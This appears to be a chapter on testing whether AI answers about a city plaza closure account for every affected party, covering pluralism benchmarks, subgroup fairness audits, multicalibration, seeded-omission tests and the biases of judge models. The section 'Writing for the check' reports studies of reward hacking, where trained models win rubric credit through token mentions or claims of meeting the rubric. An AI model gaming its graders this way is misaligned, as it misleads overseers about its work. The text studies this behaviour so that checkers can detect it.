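A response can cover separate claims more easily than it can represent how people combine them. Majer, Šnajder and Tutek (2026), in *Evaluating Pluralism in LLMs through Latent Perspectives*, compared reviews of 100 books by Goodreads users with reviews by five models. They split the human reviews into sentences and used software to group the sentences by topic, such as the plot or the ending. They then counted how many of each review's sentences fell under each topic, and sorted the reviews for each book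 into five groups. The reviews in each group had a similar mix of topics, and each group stood for one perspective.

The models wrote 100 reviews of each book. In one condition they got a plain instruction, and in another they wrote each review as a different persona, an invented person with a short description. For two of the models, the table shows how much of the human range each set of reviews covered.

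| Model and prompt | Topics covered | Perspectives covered |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini, plain | 41.4% | 35.9% |
| GPT-4.1 mini, personas | 65.5% | 50.4% |
| Gemini 2.5, plain | 71.8% | 28.5% |
| Gemini 2.5, personas | 97.9% | 33.8% |

When given personas, the Gemini model wrote about nearly every topic that people had raised, but its reviews of a typical book fell into fewer than two of the five perspective groups. Human reviews that the researchers had held back covered 97.6% of the perspectives.

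These perspectives are cruder than the views in OvertonBench, because software inferred them from topic counts and nobody asked the reviewers whether they agreed with one another. Review length may also have affected the grouping, since longer reviews have more sentences to count. The figures describe sets of 100 reviews, so they don't show what a single response would cover.

The result is still a useful warning for the plaza. A response can mention parking, deliveries, noise and safety, but treat them all as technical problems to solve before a closure. A merchant may raise the same four topics because she thinks the city has already made up its mind and won't keep its promises about parking. She would probably disagree with a checker that marked her view as covered just because the response mentioned those topics.

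### Countries and groups without a measure

OvertonBench measures whether a response covers the views of Americans in general. Wu and Bodhwani looked for studies that measured the same thing for a particular country or social group. Of the 70 works they collected, 29 specified both a kind of pluralism and whose views the model was compared with. Four of these dealt with Overton pluralism, and all four used a general population, so they found no eligible work that did this for a particular country or social group. Their criteria were strict, and they caution that the lack of eligible work doesn't prove nobody has studied the question.

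A general sample alone can't reliably show the views of a small group. If one resident in 50 has a disabled parking permit, a random sample of 60 residents contains about one permit holder on average, and about 30% of such samples contain none. A single permit holder also can't show how permit holders disagree with each other.

Wu and Bodhwani propose asking several well-sampled groups the same question and recording which views each group considers relevant or defensible. A city could do this on a small scale by interviewing 20 permit holders and 20 delivery drivers as well as running a general survey. The city should let respondents add views that aren't on the form, since they can't endorse them otherwise.

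### Views and stakes

Even a perfect opinion survey wouldn't be a universal-benefit check, because people can have strong opinions about a plan that barely affects them, or none about one that affects them a lot. The motorists' group in another city has a strong view on the plaza but almost nothing at stake. A family on a street that will receive the diverted cars may have no view because nobody has told them about the plan. Their baby can't form a view, and neither can people who aren't born yet.

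OvertonBench includes questions about whether domestic abusers should lose custody of their children to third parties and whether it is wrong to leave a dog outside all the time if it has proper shelter. A response could satisfy every group of participants on both questions, but the children and the dog took no part in the ratings. Many participants presumably had the child's or the dog's welfare in mind, so a response that satisfies them may well consider it too, but the score doesn't test whether it does.

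People can also be wrong about how a decision will affect them. Suppose a merchant believes that closing her street to cars will ruin her, when it would bring her more customers. She will feel represented by a response that predicts ruin, but acting on it would leave her worse off. A response can also represent everyone's view and help nobody. For example, "Some residents want the closure, some want exemptions and some want no change" covers all three positions but doesn't mention that the barriers would stop an ambulance.

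Opinions are more useful to a checker as clues to what people stand to gain or lose. If a resident writes "keep the street open", the city can ask what would change for her if the street closed. She may answer that she drives her father to the clinic twice a week, which gives the checker a party and an effect to look for in the response. If she answers instead that she dislikes plazas, her opinion belongs in a measure of pluralism but adds no new party to the reference list.

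### Models that play the affected parties

A city that can't reach some of the people affected could use a model to represent them. In Cooper and Velásquez's debates, the parties played by models nearly always accepted the proposed compromise. This is weak evidence that real people would accept it, because agents would vote yes if they represented their parties well and got a good offer, but also if they tended to agree with whatever a mediator proposed.

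The city could catch the worst simulations by offering the simulated disabled driver a plan that moves every parking bay a mile away and gives nothing in return. If the agent accepts, its other votes can't be relied on. A refusal shows only that the simulation can detect an obvious loss, and it may still miss what a real driver would care about.

Models may not portray social groups faithfully. Yang and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Shibani Santurkar and others that found large differences between models' answers to opinion surveys and those of demographic groups. Poole-Dayan and colleagues cite research in which asking a model to represent a population could produce harmful stereotypes. In the book review study, using 100 different personas still produced only about two of the five perspectives. The personas changed what the models wrote about more than they changed the overall outlook.

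Yang and colleagues also cite a 2025 study by Nicole Meister and others, which found that models generally describe a population's opinions more accurately when asked for the percentages directly than when they answer many times as its members. A city that wants a rough idea of how opinion is divided among disabled drivers should therefore ask for an estimate instead of running 100 simulated interviews. Either way, it should compare the result with any real survey data it has.

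Wu and Bodhwani suggest including questions on which real groups barely differ. For example, disabled and non-disabled drivers probably have similar opinions about the color of the bollards. If the simulated disabled driver turns every answer into a statement about disability, the model is probably producing a caricature. They also point out that inventing many personas doesn't show how common any of them is. If thirty simulated merchants oppose the plaza, the city shouldn't count them as thirty objections, because one model produced them all.

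It is safer to use simulated parties to suggest questions than to cast votes. A model playing a delivery driver might generate a question about where a van can turn around, and the city can ask a real driver or check a map. The answer then comes from the driver or the map, so the simulation's accuracy doesn't matter much. The city should keep a record of which points came from a model until someone has confirmed them.

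Nobody can say whether the model played the baby and the unborn residents well. The city could have written a statement such as "As a child on Mill Street, I worry about the traffic" without the model. Measurements of night-time noise and exhaust on Mill Street would be better evidence of what the child stands to lose.

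## Testing the treatment of each group

If the city measures night-time noise on Mill Street, it can also measure it on other streets and see who gets the most noise. Fairness research in machine learning makes a similar comparison between groups of people. Researchers choose a measure, such as a model's error rate, and calculate it for each group to see whether any fares worse than the others, rather than asking whether the model considered everyone. According to *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (2025), this approach begins by defining groups from information such as gender, race or age, so someone has to choose the groups before the test starts.

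The comparison avoids the argument about what counts as consideration, and a model can't improve its score by naming more parties. But it requires data on each group, and the result can look good when everybody is badly off. Suppose the city measures how two plans would change the average trip to a clinic near the plaza:

| | Plan A | Plan B |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians | 2 minutes shorter | 6 minutes longer |
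| Drivers | 1 minute longer | 6 minutes longer |
| Wheelchair users | 4 minutes longer | 6 minutes longer |
| Largest gap between groups | 6 minutes | 0 minutes |

Plan B treats the three groups equally but leaves each of them worse off than plan A does. *Toward Fair Speech Technologies* (2026), a survey of bias in speech software, lists the largest gap between groups as one measure, but finds that researchers most often report a separate figure for each group. Separate figures are better for a universal-benefit check because they show that every group does worse under plan B.

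### Errors that cancel out

A model can match the overall figures and still be wrong about every group. Wu and Bodhwani give a hypothetical example with two groups of equal size. In the first, 80% of people prefer an option, and in the second, 20% do. A model predicts the reverse, 20% and 80%. The real and predicted overall figures are both 50%.

They measure the mismatch with total variation distance, which is half the sum of the differences between two sets of shares:

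$$\text{TV} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_y |P(y)-Q(y)|$$

The distance is 0 for the whole population and $\frac{1}{2}(0.6+0.6) = 0.6$ within each group, on a scale from 0 to 1. If the groups were residents with and without garages, and the option was to keep street parking, the city would get both groups' wishes backwards. Comparing the groups' errors wouldn't reveal the problem either, because the distance is the same for both, so the city has to look at how large each group's error is.

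### How quickly groups multiply

People belong to many groups at once. Ten yes-or-no attributes, such as whether someone drives, rents or uses a wheelchair, give $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ combinations. A test with 10,000 cases would have fewer than ten per combination on average, and probably none for some combinations.

A subgroup can also leave attributes unspecified. For example, "wheelchair users who rent" specifies only two of the ten. Each attribute then has three settings (yes, no or either), which gives $3^{10} - 1 = 59{,}048$ subgroups, not counting the one that includes everybody.

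Ten cases are too few to judge a group by. Suppose a model handles 80% of cases correctly in all 1,024 combinations, and the city tests ten cases from each. The model still has about a 59% chance of scoring 30% or less on at least one combination. *Stylized Meta-Album* (2025) warns that the worst group's score becomes unreliable when there are many small groups, and suggests using the few worst groups instead of just one.

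Choosing the groups after seeing the results is even less reliable. Any imperfect model is unfair to the group made up of everyone it got wrong, so the tester has to declare the groups in advance.

### Auditing a declared class of subgroups

Testing only a few broad groups can miss serious discrimination. Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017), in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, describe a model that accepts only black men and white women. Suppose the city uses this model to issue permits for driving onto the plaza, and 100 people from each of four groups apply:

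| | Men | Women | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black applicants | 100 approved | 0 approved | 50% |
| White applicants | 0 approved | 100 approved | 50% |
| Approval rate | 50% | 50% | 50% |

The approval rates are equal by race and by sex, yet the model rejects every black woman and every white man. Kearns and colleagues therefore test a whole class of subgroups that the auditor declares in advance, such as every combination of certain attributes. For each subgroup $g$, let $\alpha(g)$ be its share of the population and $\beta(g)$ the gap between its approval rate and the overall rate. The model passes if

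$$\alpha(g)\,\beta(g) \leq \gamma$$

for every subgroup in the class, where $\gamma$ is the amount of unfairness the auditor will tolerate. Black women make up a quarter of the applicants and their approval rate is 50 points below the average, so the product is $0.25 \times 0.5 = 0.125$.

Multiplying by group size prevents a few unlucky cases from making the model fail the audit. It also keeps the amount of data manageable, because the number of cases needed grows with the number of attributes, not the much larger number of subgroups. But it leaves small groups with less protection. If $\gamma$ is 0.01, the model can approve a group with 2% of the applicants at a rate 50 percentage points below average and still pass. If one applicant in 200 is a dialysis patient, the model could reject all of them, and those rejections would not make it fail. A universal-benefit check would need a separate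 test for such a group.

The audit itself uses a second model:

1. The city runs the permit model on many applications and records each decision with the applicant's protected attributes.
2. The auditor trains the second model to predict the decisions from those attributes alone, using only rules from the declared class.
3. If a rule predicts the decisions clearly better than guessing, it points to a subgroup with an unusual approval rate. In the example, "reject black women and approve everyone else" matches 75% of the decisions.
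4. The auditor calculates the subgroup's approval rate to confirm the finding.

With ten attributes, a computer can try all 59,048 subgroups. With 40, there are about 12 billion billion. Kearns and colleagues prove that auditing is essentially as hard as weak agnostic learning, which means finding a rule that beats guessing even if no rule fits the data perfectly. Under standard assumptions in computer science, no method can audit quickly on every dataset, even when the subgroups are defined by simple combinations of yes-or-no attributes. Ordinary learning methods often work in practice, so an auditor can still find real violations, but an unfairly treated subgroup may exist even if the auditor's method finds nothing.

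Kearns and colleagues also used the audit to train a fairer model. One algorithm learned to make predictions, a second looked for the subgroup that the first treated worst, and the first was then penalized for how it treated that subgroup. They tested this on 1,994 American communities, predicting which had high rates of violent crime. They defined the subgroups by 18 attributes, mostly about race, and measured how often the model wrongly labeled a community as high-crime.

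The resulting models ranged from one with a 21% error rate and no measured unfairness to one with a 12% error rate and an unfairness of 0.025. Always predicting low crime would have been wrong about 30% of the time. The researchers measured these results on the same data they used for training, so a model could do worse on new communities.

### Accurate predictions for every subgroup

Equal rates aren't always the right goal. Tay-Sachs, a genetic disease, is much more common among Ashkenazi Jews than in the general population, so forcing predictions to be equal across groups would understate Ashkenazi Jews' risk. *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2017) uses this example to argue instead for multicalibration, which requires accurate predictions for every subgroup in a declared class.

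Predictions are calibrated if events happen about as often as predicted. Suppose a model gives each of 200 households near the plaza a 30% chance of more traffic noise after the closure, and the noise increases for 60 of them. The predictions are calibrated overall but not for each group. The noise increases for 45 of the 50 households facing Mill Street and 15 of the other 150. Predictions calibrated for each group would have been 90% for Mill Street and 10% elsewhere.

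If the declared class includes "faces Mill Street", the training method will correct this. Within each subgroup in the class, it groups the members who received the same prediction and compares that prediction with how often the event happened among them. If the difference exceeds a tolerance, the method shifts those predictions. Because subgroups can overlap, correcting one may push another past the tolerance, so the method repeats the search until every subgroup is within it. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prove that the number of corrections is limited, although finding the next subgroup to correct can be as hard as auditing.

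The guarantee covers every subgroup in the class above a minimum size, with little loss of overall accuracy. It doesn't cover the subgroup "bedroom at the front" if nobody recorded which way the bedrooms face. It also can't correct misleading data. If the city's past records understate noise in poor areas because fewer people there complained, accurate predictions of those records will understate it too.

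A checker who compares error rates can reject well-calibrated predictions. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues imagine ten days of forecasts for two cities. The forecast gives city A an 80% chance of rain every day and city B a 20% chance, and it rains on eight days in A and two in B. Both sets of forecasts are calibrated, but on sunny days the forecast chance of rain is much higher in A than in B. A's mayor could call this unfair, even though nobody could have known in advance which of A's days would be sunny.

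Later work has made multicalibration easier to use. Tax, Haimovich and colleagues (2025), in *MCGrad*, argue that practitioners often struggle to define protected groups. Their method needs only a list of features, such as age and country, and searches for the combinations where predictions are too high or too low. Meta uses it in hundreds of models and reports that it did significantly better than a standard correction on 24 of 27 models in live tests. The tests measured predictive performance, not whether any group of users ended up better off.

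The correction isn't always needed. *Discretization-free Multicalibration through Loss Minimization over Tree Ensembles* (2025) found that ordinary training alone sometimes produced predictions that were well calibrated for subgroups, although a further correction generally reduced the remaining error.

### Protecting groups without labels

Many services don't know their users' race, first language or disability. *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* (Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues, 2018) describes a way to protect the worst-off group without data on who belongs to it, by concentrating training on the people for whom the model does badly.

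Write $\ell$ for a person's loss, which measures how badly the model serves them. Ordinary training minimizes the average loss. The new method ignores losses below a threshold $\eta$ and minimizes the average of the squared excess:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max(\ell-\eta,\,0)^2\big]$$

Suppose one model gives nine people a loss of 1 and a tenth person a loss of 5, while another gives all ten a loss of 2. The average losses are 1.4 and 2, so ordinary training selects the first model. With a threshold of 1, the new scores are 1.6 and 1, so the second model does better.

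To get a guarantee, someone must set a floor on the smallest group's share of the population, $\alpha_{\min}$. The method then looks for a model that does well on every population within a certain statistical distance of the real one:

$$r = \left(\frac{1}{\alpha_{\min}}-1\right)^2$$

This range includes a population made up entirely of any one group above the floor, so the worst loss in the range is at least as high as that group's loss. Lowering the floor from 20% to 1% raises $r$ from 16 to 9,801. Training must then account for many populations that don't correspond to any real group, and the guarantee can become too loose to be useful.

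Hashimoto and colleagues tested the method on software that suggests the next word as someone types. About 1,000 paid workers copied tweets in either African-American English or standard American English, then rated the software. The researchers used the answers to simulate what would happen as dissatisfied users left. For African-American English, the new method raised median satisfaction from 3.7 to 4.0 out of 5, and the share of users who would keep using the software from 70% to 85%. For standard American English, satisfaction fell slightly. The workers were copying an assigned dialect, so their ratings may differ from those of people who normally write in it.

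The method can also treat noise as a minority group. If someone deliberately enters nonsense, the model will have a high loss on their data, and training will push the model to fit that data. Hashimoto and colleagues consider the method unsuitable for decisions about loans or criminal justice, partly because the people it protects may not match the groups that have historically suffered discrimination.

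*Demographic-Agnostic Fairness without Harm* (2025) presents a method in which software learns its own way of dividing people into groups. The method's guarantee weakens as those groups diverge from the real ones, so a checker who has labels for the real groups should still test them afterwards. The checker should also choose the measure carefully, because the result can depend on it. In *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* (2025), a fairness adjustment reduced accuracy for the worst-off combination of groups by 13.3 points on average, but reduced balanced accuracy by only 3.2 points. Balanced accuracy gives equal weight to accuracy on yes cases and accuracy on no cases.

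### Measuring users, suppliers and the platform separately

The groups in these tests mostly play the same role, such as applicant or user. Recommender systems, which suggest things like films and restaurants, also affect the people who supply what they recommend. In 2017, Robin Burke proposed treating fairness to users and fairness to suppliers as separate goals. The platform that runs the system has its own interests as well. Suppose a delivery app can rank ten cafés near the plaza in two ways:

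| | Ranking 1 | Ranking 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Users' average satisfaction, out of 5 | 4.4 | 4.3 |
| Orders going to the five least-recommended cafés | 4% | 25% |
| Platform's weekly commission | $9,000 | $8,700 |

A test based only on users' answers or only on commission would favor ranking 1 and would not show that half the cafés get almost no orders.

FairRec, an algorithm that Gourab Patro and colleagues published in 2020, sets separate standards for suppliers and users. It guarantees most suppliers a minimum amount of exposure. It also guarantees that no user would prefer another user's recommendations once one item is removed from that other list. With separate standards, a checker can report a failure on one side that an average could hide. The city would still need a rule for combining the groups' outcomes to choose between the rankings.

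The table has measurements for only three of the affected parties. It leaves out the app's couriers and the people who live above the cafés and hear mopeds at midnight.

### Changing only a person's group

A language model often writes advice instead of making predictions about a list of people, so there may be no error rates to compare. The checker can instead ask the same question twice, changing only the group. *Toward Fair Speech Technologies* describes the standard behind this test, counterfactual fairness, which requires the output to stay the same when only the group changes. The nursing example is a test of this kind. Swapping the candidates' genders barely changed how often GPT-3.5 chose the woman.

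Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Equitable System-Prompt Selection via Constrained Mixed-Strategy GroupDRO*, used a similar design for questions about health and personal finance. They wrote 60 finance questions and rephrased each one to suggest different users. The versions varied in language (English or Chinese), the user's financial knowledge and assets, and whether the user asked directly, was confused or had a misconception. This produced $2 \times 2 \times 2 \times 3 = 24$ groups and 1,440 versions. A good answer had to include the same information for every version of a question, so an answer that left out a risk for users with little financial knowledge would score worse.

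The researchers then looked for standing instructions that would protect the worst-served groups. From a pool of 55, they chose a weighted mix that made the worst group's score as good as possible while keeping the average nearly as good as the best single instruction's. Across five models and both subjects, the mix reduced the average loss by 13.1% and the worst loss by 13.7%, compared with no added instructions. The worst groups got better answers, but the average improved by nearly the same proportion, so the relative gap hardly narrowed.

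These tests vary the person who asks. In a universal-benefit check, the city asks about a decision that may harm other people, so the checker should vary the description of those people instead. For example, it could ask the model whether to send the diverted cars down Mill Street, describing the residents as mostly homeowners in one version and mostly renters in the other. If the model recommends Mill Street in 20 of 50 runs for homeowners and 32 of 50 for renters, the difference is 24 percentage points, with a standard error of about 10. That would be fairly good evidence that the model gives renters less weight, provided both versions describe the same street.

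The test works only for differences that shouldn't affect the advice. It doesn't work for replacing "residents who walk easily" with "residents who use wheelchairs", which should change the advice. A model can also pass by ignoring both groups, for example by recommending Mill Street whether the residents are homeowners or renters and never mentioning them, though they would be exposed to the noise either way.

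### Benchmarks for one neglected group

Another approach is to choose a group that models are likely to overlook and write many questions that affect it. Checkers who count animals as affected can use AnimalHarmBench, which takes this approach. Faunalytics' *Assessing Artificial Intelligence For Animal Welfare Biases* describes the benchmark's first version, which has 4,350 questions. Of these, 1,850 come from six Reddit communities about animals. The other 2,500 combine 50 kinds of animal with 50 templates, such as "What are [animal] good for?", so a researcher can compare answers to the same question about dogs and fish.

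Three language models judged the answers. The developers found significant differences between models and between kinds of animal, but noticed that the judges tended to give their own answers higher scores. Cooper and Velásquez's advice to use a judge from a different company applies here too.

The second version, now called ANIMA, scores answers on 13 aspects of moral reasoning. *Which AI Cares Most About Animals?* describes asking each model 114 questions ten times each, for a total of 1,140 answers per model. The repeats show how much a model's answers vary, but the test covers only 114 situations.

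*An empirical review of the Animal Harm Benchmark* examines whether higher scores correspond to lower risk, and whether equal differences in score correspond to equal differences in risk. Anyone who writes a benchmark for a neglected group should test both. A model that adds "consider the animals" to every answer might score well without improving how anyone treats animals.

How a question raises the issue also matters. *Do LLMs Hold Their Values?* (Luong, Chen and colleagues, 2026) criticizes AnimalHarmBench for relying on single, explicitly framed questions, when animal welfare often comes up only implicitly in everyday requests. ANIMA includes some neutral prompts, but it still grades text. *Your AI Travel Agent Would Book You a Bullfight* (2026) points out that text benchmarks don't measure what a model does when it has tools, and tests models that book trips. *HarvestBench* (2026) tests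 whether AI agents will give something up to avoid killing animals.

In the travel test, an agent choosing at random would avoid the harmful option 65% of the time. *Would your AI travel agent book a bullfight?*, a post about the benchmark, warns against treating a lower score as proof of indifference, because the harmful option was also the best match for the user's request. The post adds that other unrepresented parties would need separate evaluations. For example, a city can't use a model's score on animals to determine whether it overlooks dialysis patients.

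### People who appear in no data

Comparing groups requires records, and some affected people have none. Hashimoto and colleagues note that no algorithm can control the loss for a group that has almost no chance of appearing in the samples. This applies even to methods that don't need group labels, because they find badly served people by looking at the losses of people in the samples.

Suppose the city surveys 5,000 visitors to the plaza and every subgroup, including wheelchair users, reports a better experience than before. Families on Mill Street who never visit the plaza may still have more noise outside their bedrooms. Dividing the visitors into smaller groups won't reveal this, because the survey left those families out. Similarly, testing the permit model on subgroups of applicants would miss drivers who didn't apply because they couldn't read the form.

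A group-swap test or a special benchmark can partly get around this, since someone can write questions about a party without records of it. These tests show how a model treats the party in text, but they don't measure what happens to the party in real life. The city can compare the families' noise before and after the bollards only if it puts a meter on Mill Street before installing them, and it will do that only if somebody has already thought of Mill Street.

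## Testing the checker and running a complete check

A checker can pass a plaza response that never mentions the families on Mill Street. To estimate how often this happens, the city can take a response that deals with the families, delete the parts about them and run the check again. A party removed for this purpose is called a seeded omission.

### Planting an omission

1. Someone who knows the street prepares a response that covers all 14 parties on the reference list.
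2. They make 14 copies, remove a different party from each, and smooth the text so that it still reads naturally.
3. The checker grades the intact response and the copies several times each, in random order, without knowing which is which.
4. The city records how often the checker reports the party that is missing, and how often it reports a party as missing from the intact response.

The city needs both rates, because a checker that objects to everything catches every omission. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) ran this kind of test on notes of medical consultations. One of their judges flagged 99% of the notes with an omission, but it also flagged 98.7% of the intact ones.

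It is hard to remove every trace of a party from a response. Fox and colleagues made 126 attempts to delete a fact completely from a note, and 55 failed, mostly because some trace of the fact remained or the note no longer read naturally. If the city deletes the paragraph on ambulances, the sentence about bollards may still mention "emergency access", so a person should confirm each deletion. Deleting a paragraph also shortens the response, which may affect the checker's result. Adding a few sentences about paving can restore the length.

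A handful of runs isn't enough to measure how reliable the checker is. If it detects 45 of 50 omissions, the standard error is about 4 percentage points. If it raises no false alarms in 20 readings of the intact response, the true rate could still be as high as 14%. The results should also be broken down by party, because a checker that detects every omission of 13 of the parties but always misses the people who sleep in the shop doorways has an average detection rate of 93%.

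### With and without the original

Spotting a deletion is a different task when the checker can see the original text. Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) tested 14 models on this task in *AbsenceBench*. They removed about a tenth of the lines from poems, number sequences and changes to computer code, showed each model both versions, and asked what was missing. An ordinary file-comparison program would find every deletion, but the best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, averaged an F1 score of 71.2%, and no model scored above 40% on the code changes.

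Three models scored about 99% at spotting stray lines inserted into poems, but only 74%, 33% and 30% at spotting deleted lines. Fu and colleagues suggest that a language model's attention mechanism works by matching pieces of text that are present, so it has nothing to match where a line is missing. Putting a marker at each gap raised scores by 35.7% on average, but a checker can't use that remedy because whoever places the marker must already know where the gap is.

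These models are now old, and their scores don't directly predict how well a checker would do on the plaza example. Recalling dozens of exact lines from a long poem is in some ways harder than detecting that a one-page answer ignores ambulances. But the poem test gives the model the missing lines, while a checker without a reference list has to identify the missing ambulances on its own.

Fox and colleagues' test from August 2026 is closer to that situation. Their judges saw the transcript of a consultation and a note based on it, but not the intact version of the note. The researchers measured how often a judge scored a flawed note below its intact version, where guessing would give 50%. Across eight designs, the judges did so 79% to 94% of the time when the flaw was an added or altered fact, and 50% to 63% of the time when it was an omission. A Gemini judge that ran two of the designs had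 similar results: about 95% for additions and alterations, and 55% and 68% for omissions.

Asking the judge whether anything important was missing didn't solve this. With one yes-or-no design, the question raised the detection rate for notes with an omission from 10% to 40%, but false alarms rose from 9% to 32%. Asking eight times and combining the answers helped only slightly. Letting the judge reason at length helped more, though the gap between additions and omissions widened.

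The most useful change was to have a model list the facts in the transcript and then check the note for each one. When it flagged any note missing a critical fact, this method caught 24.6% of the notes with an omission and wrongly flagged 2.7% of the intact ones. A single long prompt that told the judge to do the same thing caught 36.9% and wrongly flagged 6.2%, so even the best method missed most of the omissions. These results call for some caution because Fox and colleagues sell evaluation tools and designed the first method, but they published the test notes and the judgments.

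They also found that averaging the verdicts discards useful evidence. An intact note covered 95.3% of the listed facts on average, and a note with an omission covered 92.9%, a difference too small to act on. At the same false alarm rate of 2.1%, a cut-off on the average caught 7.6% of the flawed notes, while the rule about critical facts caught 20.6% using the same individual verdicts. The city should similarly treat "ambulance crews: absent" as a separate finding, not just as a slightly lower coverage score.

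On real notes from commercial products, false alarms rose to 22.4% for the fact-by-fact method and 44.2% for the long prompt, because real notes leave out many small things. The city should therefore plant omissions in the kind of response it expects to check, not only in polished ones.

Omissions are hard to spot when reviewing the reference list, just as they are when reviewing the response. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Is Not Enumerating*, planted errors in lists and found that models noticed extra items six to seven times as often as missing ones. After subtracting false alarms on correct lists, they found detection rates of about 30% for extra items and 9% for missing ones, and the 9% wasn't clearly above zero. A reviewer can judge each listed item but has to work out the list again to find a missing one. A model's judgment that the city's list looks complete is therefore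 weak evidence that it is.

Chen and colleagues mostly didn't let the models reason. When they let GPT-5.1 reason, it wrote lists about as well as it judged single items, as long as a simple rule defined the list. "Words with more than eight letters" is such a rule, but nobody has one for the people a street closure affects.

### Preferences for long answers and for a judge's own work

Seeded omissions measure one kind of error, but judge models may also give higher marks for reasons unrelated to the parties. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) tested five models from 2024 and 2025 on pairs of answers that should have tied, including pairs in which one answer was a padded version of the other. The score is the share of verdicts favoring the target answer minus the share against it.

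| Judge | Preference for the longer answer | Preference for formatted text over plain prose |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.72 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.68 |

Formatting mattered more than length for every judge except Llama 3.3, for which the two were about equal. In a small comparison, two people chose the formatted answer 57% of the time, while all the judges except GPT-4o chose it 73% to 97% of the time. All five judges usually preferred the longer answer when it was more complete, so their preference for length wasn't always a bias.

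Soumik compared nine remedies. In the most successful, the judge scored both answers against a rubric and reasoned step by step, then repeated this with the answers in the opposite order. If the two verdicts differed, it declared a tie. Agreement with people's preferences rose by 11.5 percentage points for Claude Sonnet 4 and 7.5 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The gains for GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro were small enough to be due to chance. A newer judge may have different preferences, but the city can easily test for them by padding a response with filler, or removing its bullet points, and seeing whether the marks change.

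A judge can still favor its own work when the check is split into yes-or-no questions. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, tested this with criteria that a program could verify, such as "no commas". When a response failed a criterion, some judges were more than 50% more likely to wrongly pass it if they had written the response. On medical conversations, where the criteria were more subjective, the bias shifted models' scores by up to 10 points. But Llama 4 Maverick was harder on its own medical answers than on other models'.

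A majority vote among five judges from different model families reduced the bias but didn't remove it. Criteria that penalize a fault were especially vulnerable to it, so the verdict on the plaza rubric's "claims that nobody will lose from the closure" is worth rechecking whenever the judge and the writer are related models.

### How small errors add up

Suppose a checker is right about each party 90% of the time, its mistakes are independent, and it passes a response only if it marks all 14 parties as present. A response that covers all 14 passes with probability

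$$0.9^{14} \approx 0.23$$

and a response that omits one party passes with probability

$$0.9^{13} \times 0.1 \approx 0.025$$

Few incomplete responses get through, but the check rejects more than three quarters of the complete ones. Accepting a response with one or two parties marked absent fixes that at a high price:

| Marked present | Complete response passes | Response missing one party passes |
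|---|---|---|
| All 14 | 23% | 2.5% |
| At least 13 | 58% | 29% |
| At least 12 | 84% | 65% |

The city can also apply the strict rule only to the parties it considers essential. With four essential parties, a complete response passes 66% of the time, and one that omits an essential party passes about 7% of the time. The rule doesn't catch omissions of the other ten parties.

It is usually better for the checker to list likely omissions than to give a verdict. For a complete response, the list would contain 1.4 parties on average, all wrongly flagged. For a response missing one party, it would contain 2.2 on average and include the real omission 90% of the time. A clerk can reread the response for two parties in a few minutes.

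A good judge can realistically reach 90% accuracy on clear criteria. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei et al., 2026) found that GPT-oss-120b agreed with the majority of three stronger judges on 92.1% of medical criteria, though on *MoReBench* the same model agreed less closely with human experts. On the medical criteria, wrong passes made up 4.8% of its decisions. If 30% of those criteria were unmet, the judge would have passed 16% of the unmet ones, so its overall accuracy would overstate how well it catches failures.

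The two kinds of mistake should therefore go into the calculation separately. If a checker wrongly reports 3% of the parties that are present as missing and overlooks 40% of those that are missing, a complete response passes 65% of the time and a response missing one party passes 27% of the time. The calculation also assumes that the checker's mistakes are independent. If they cluster in a few confusingly written responses, a 90% accurate checker could pass up to 90% of complete responses.

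### Writing for the check

Anyone who knows that the checker counts affected parties can write a response that scores well without helping anyone. Models can learn to do this in training. Mahmoud and colleagues trained a small model to satisfy rubrics, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, and had three stronger judges review the criteria that GPT-4o-mini had newly begun to mark as met. On medical questions, the stronger judges unanimously rejected 39% of these early in training and 65% by the end.

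With GPT-oss-120b as the judge, the figure stayed between 15% and 21%. But even with this better judge, the trained model's answers became more complete but less accurate, relevant and concise, and judges that graded without a rubric preferred the untrained model. A response that names every party on the list may therefore be less useful for deciding whether to close the street.

The wrongly credited answers fell into three groups of similar size. Some met only part of a criterion, some never stated the required point, and others said something only related to it. *MetaRubric* (2026) describes a related failure, "vacuous credit", in which a judge gives a high score to empty assurances or generic safety advice. *OPD Before RL* (2026) found responses that scored well partly by claiming to be correct or to satisfy the rubric. To correct this, it regraded them with a judge that had to quote supporting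 text for each criterion it marked as met.

For the plaza, each trick has a measure that exposes it:

| Trick | Example | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| Long list | "Tourists, dog walkers and future generations will notice too." | Share of the named parties with a material stake |
| Token mention | "We have taken full account of ambulances." | Coverage that requires a stated stake or a traced effect |
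| Invented party | "Tram passengers will need a new stop." | Validity |
| Easy parties only | Thirteen parties, but no ambulance crews | Separate result for essential parties |
| Phrases that suit one judge | Wording that the judge accepts too readily | Gap between that judge and a stronger one |

The fourth trick works because most rubrics add up points. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) notes that a response that misses a critical criterion can make up the lost points on easier ones, and that one alternative is to group criteria so that every criterion in a group must be met.

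*Rubric Dropout* (2026) measures the last trick by having a stronger judge from a different model family regrade the responses and recording the share of criteria that only the original judge marks as met. The stronger judge can also be wrong, but a rise in this share over time suggests that the writer is adapting to the original judge. The city can also keep part of the rubric private, because a system that sees the criteria can match their keywords (*When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt*, 2026).

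### The street closure from start to finish

The figures in this example are invented. The city wants to check a model's recommendation to close the two blocks all day.

**Scope.** The city uses the scope it declared earlier, which covers three options, five years and a radius of one kilometre.

**Reference list.** The earlier lists by city staff and a language model together contain 14 known parties, and the capture-recapture estimate of the total is about 15.

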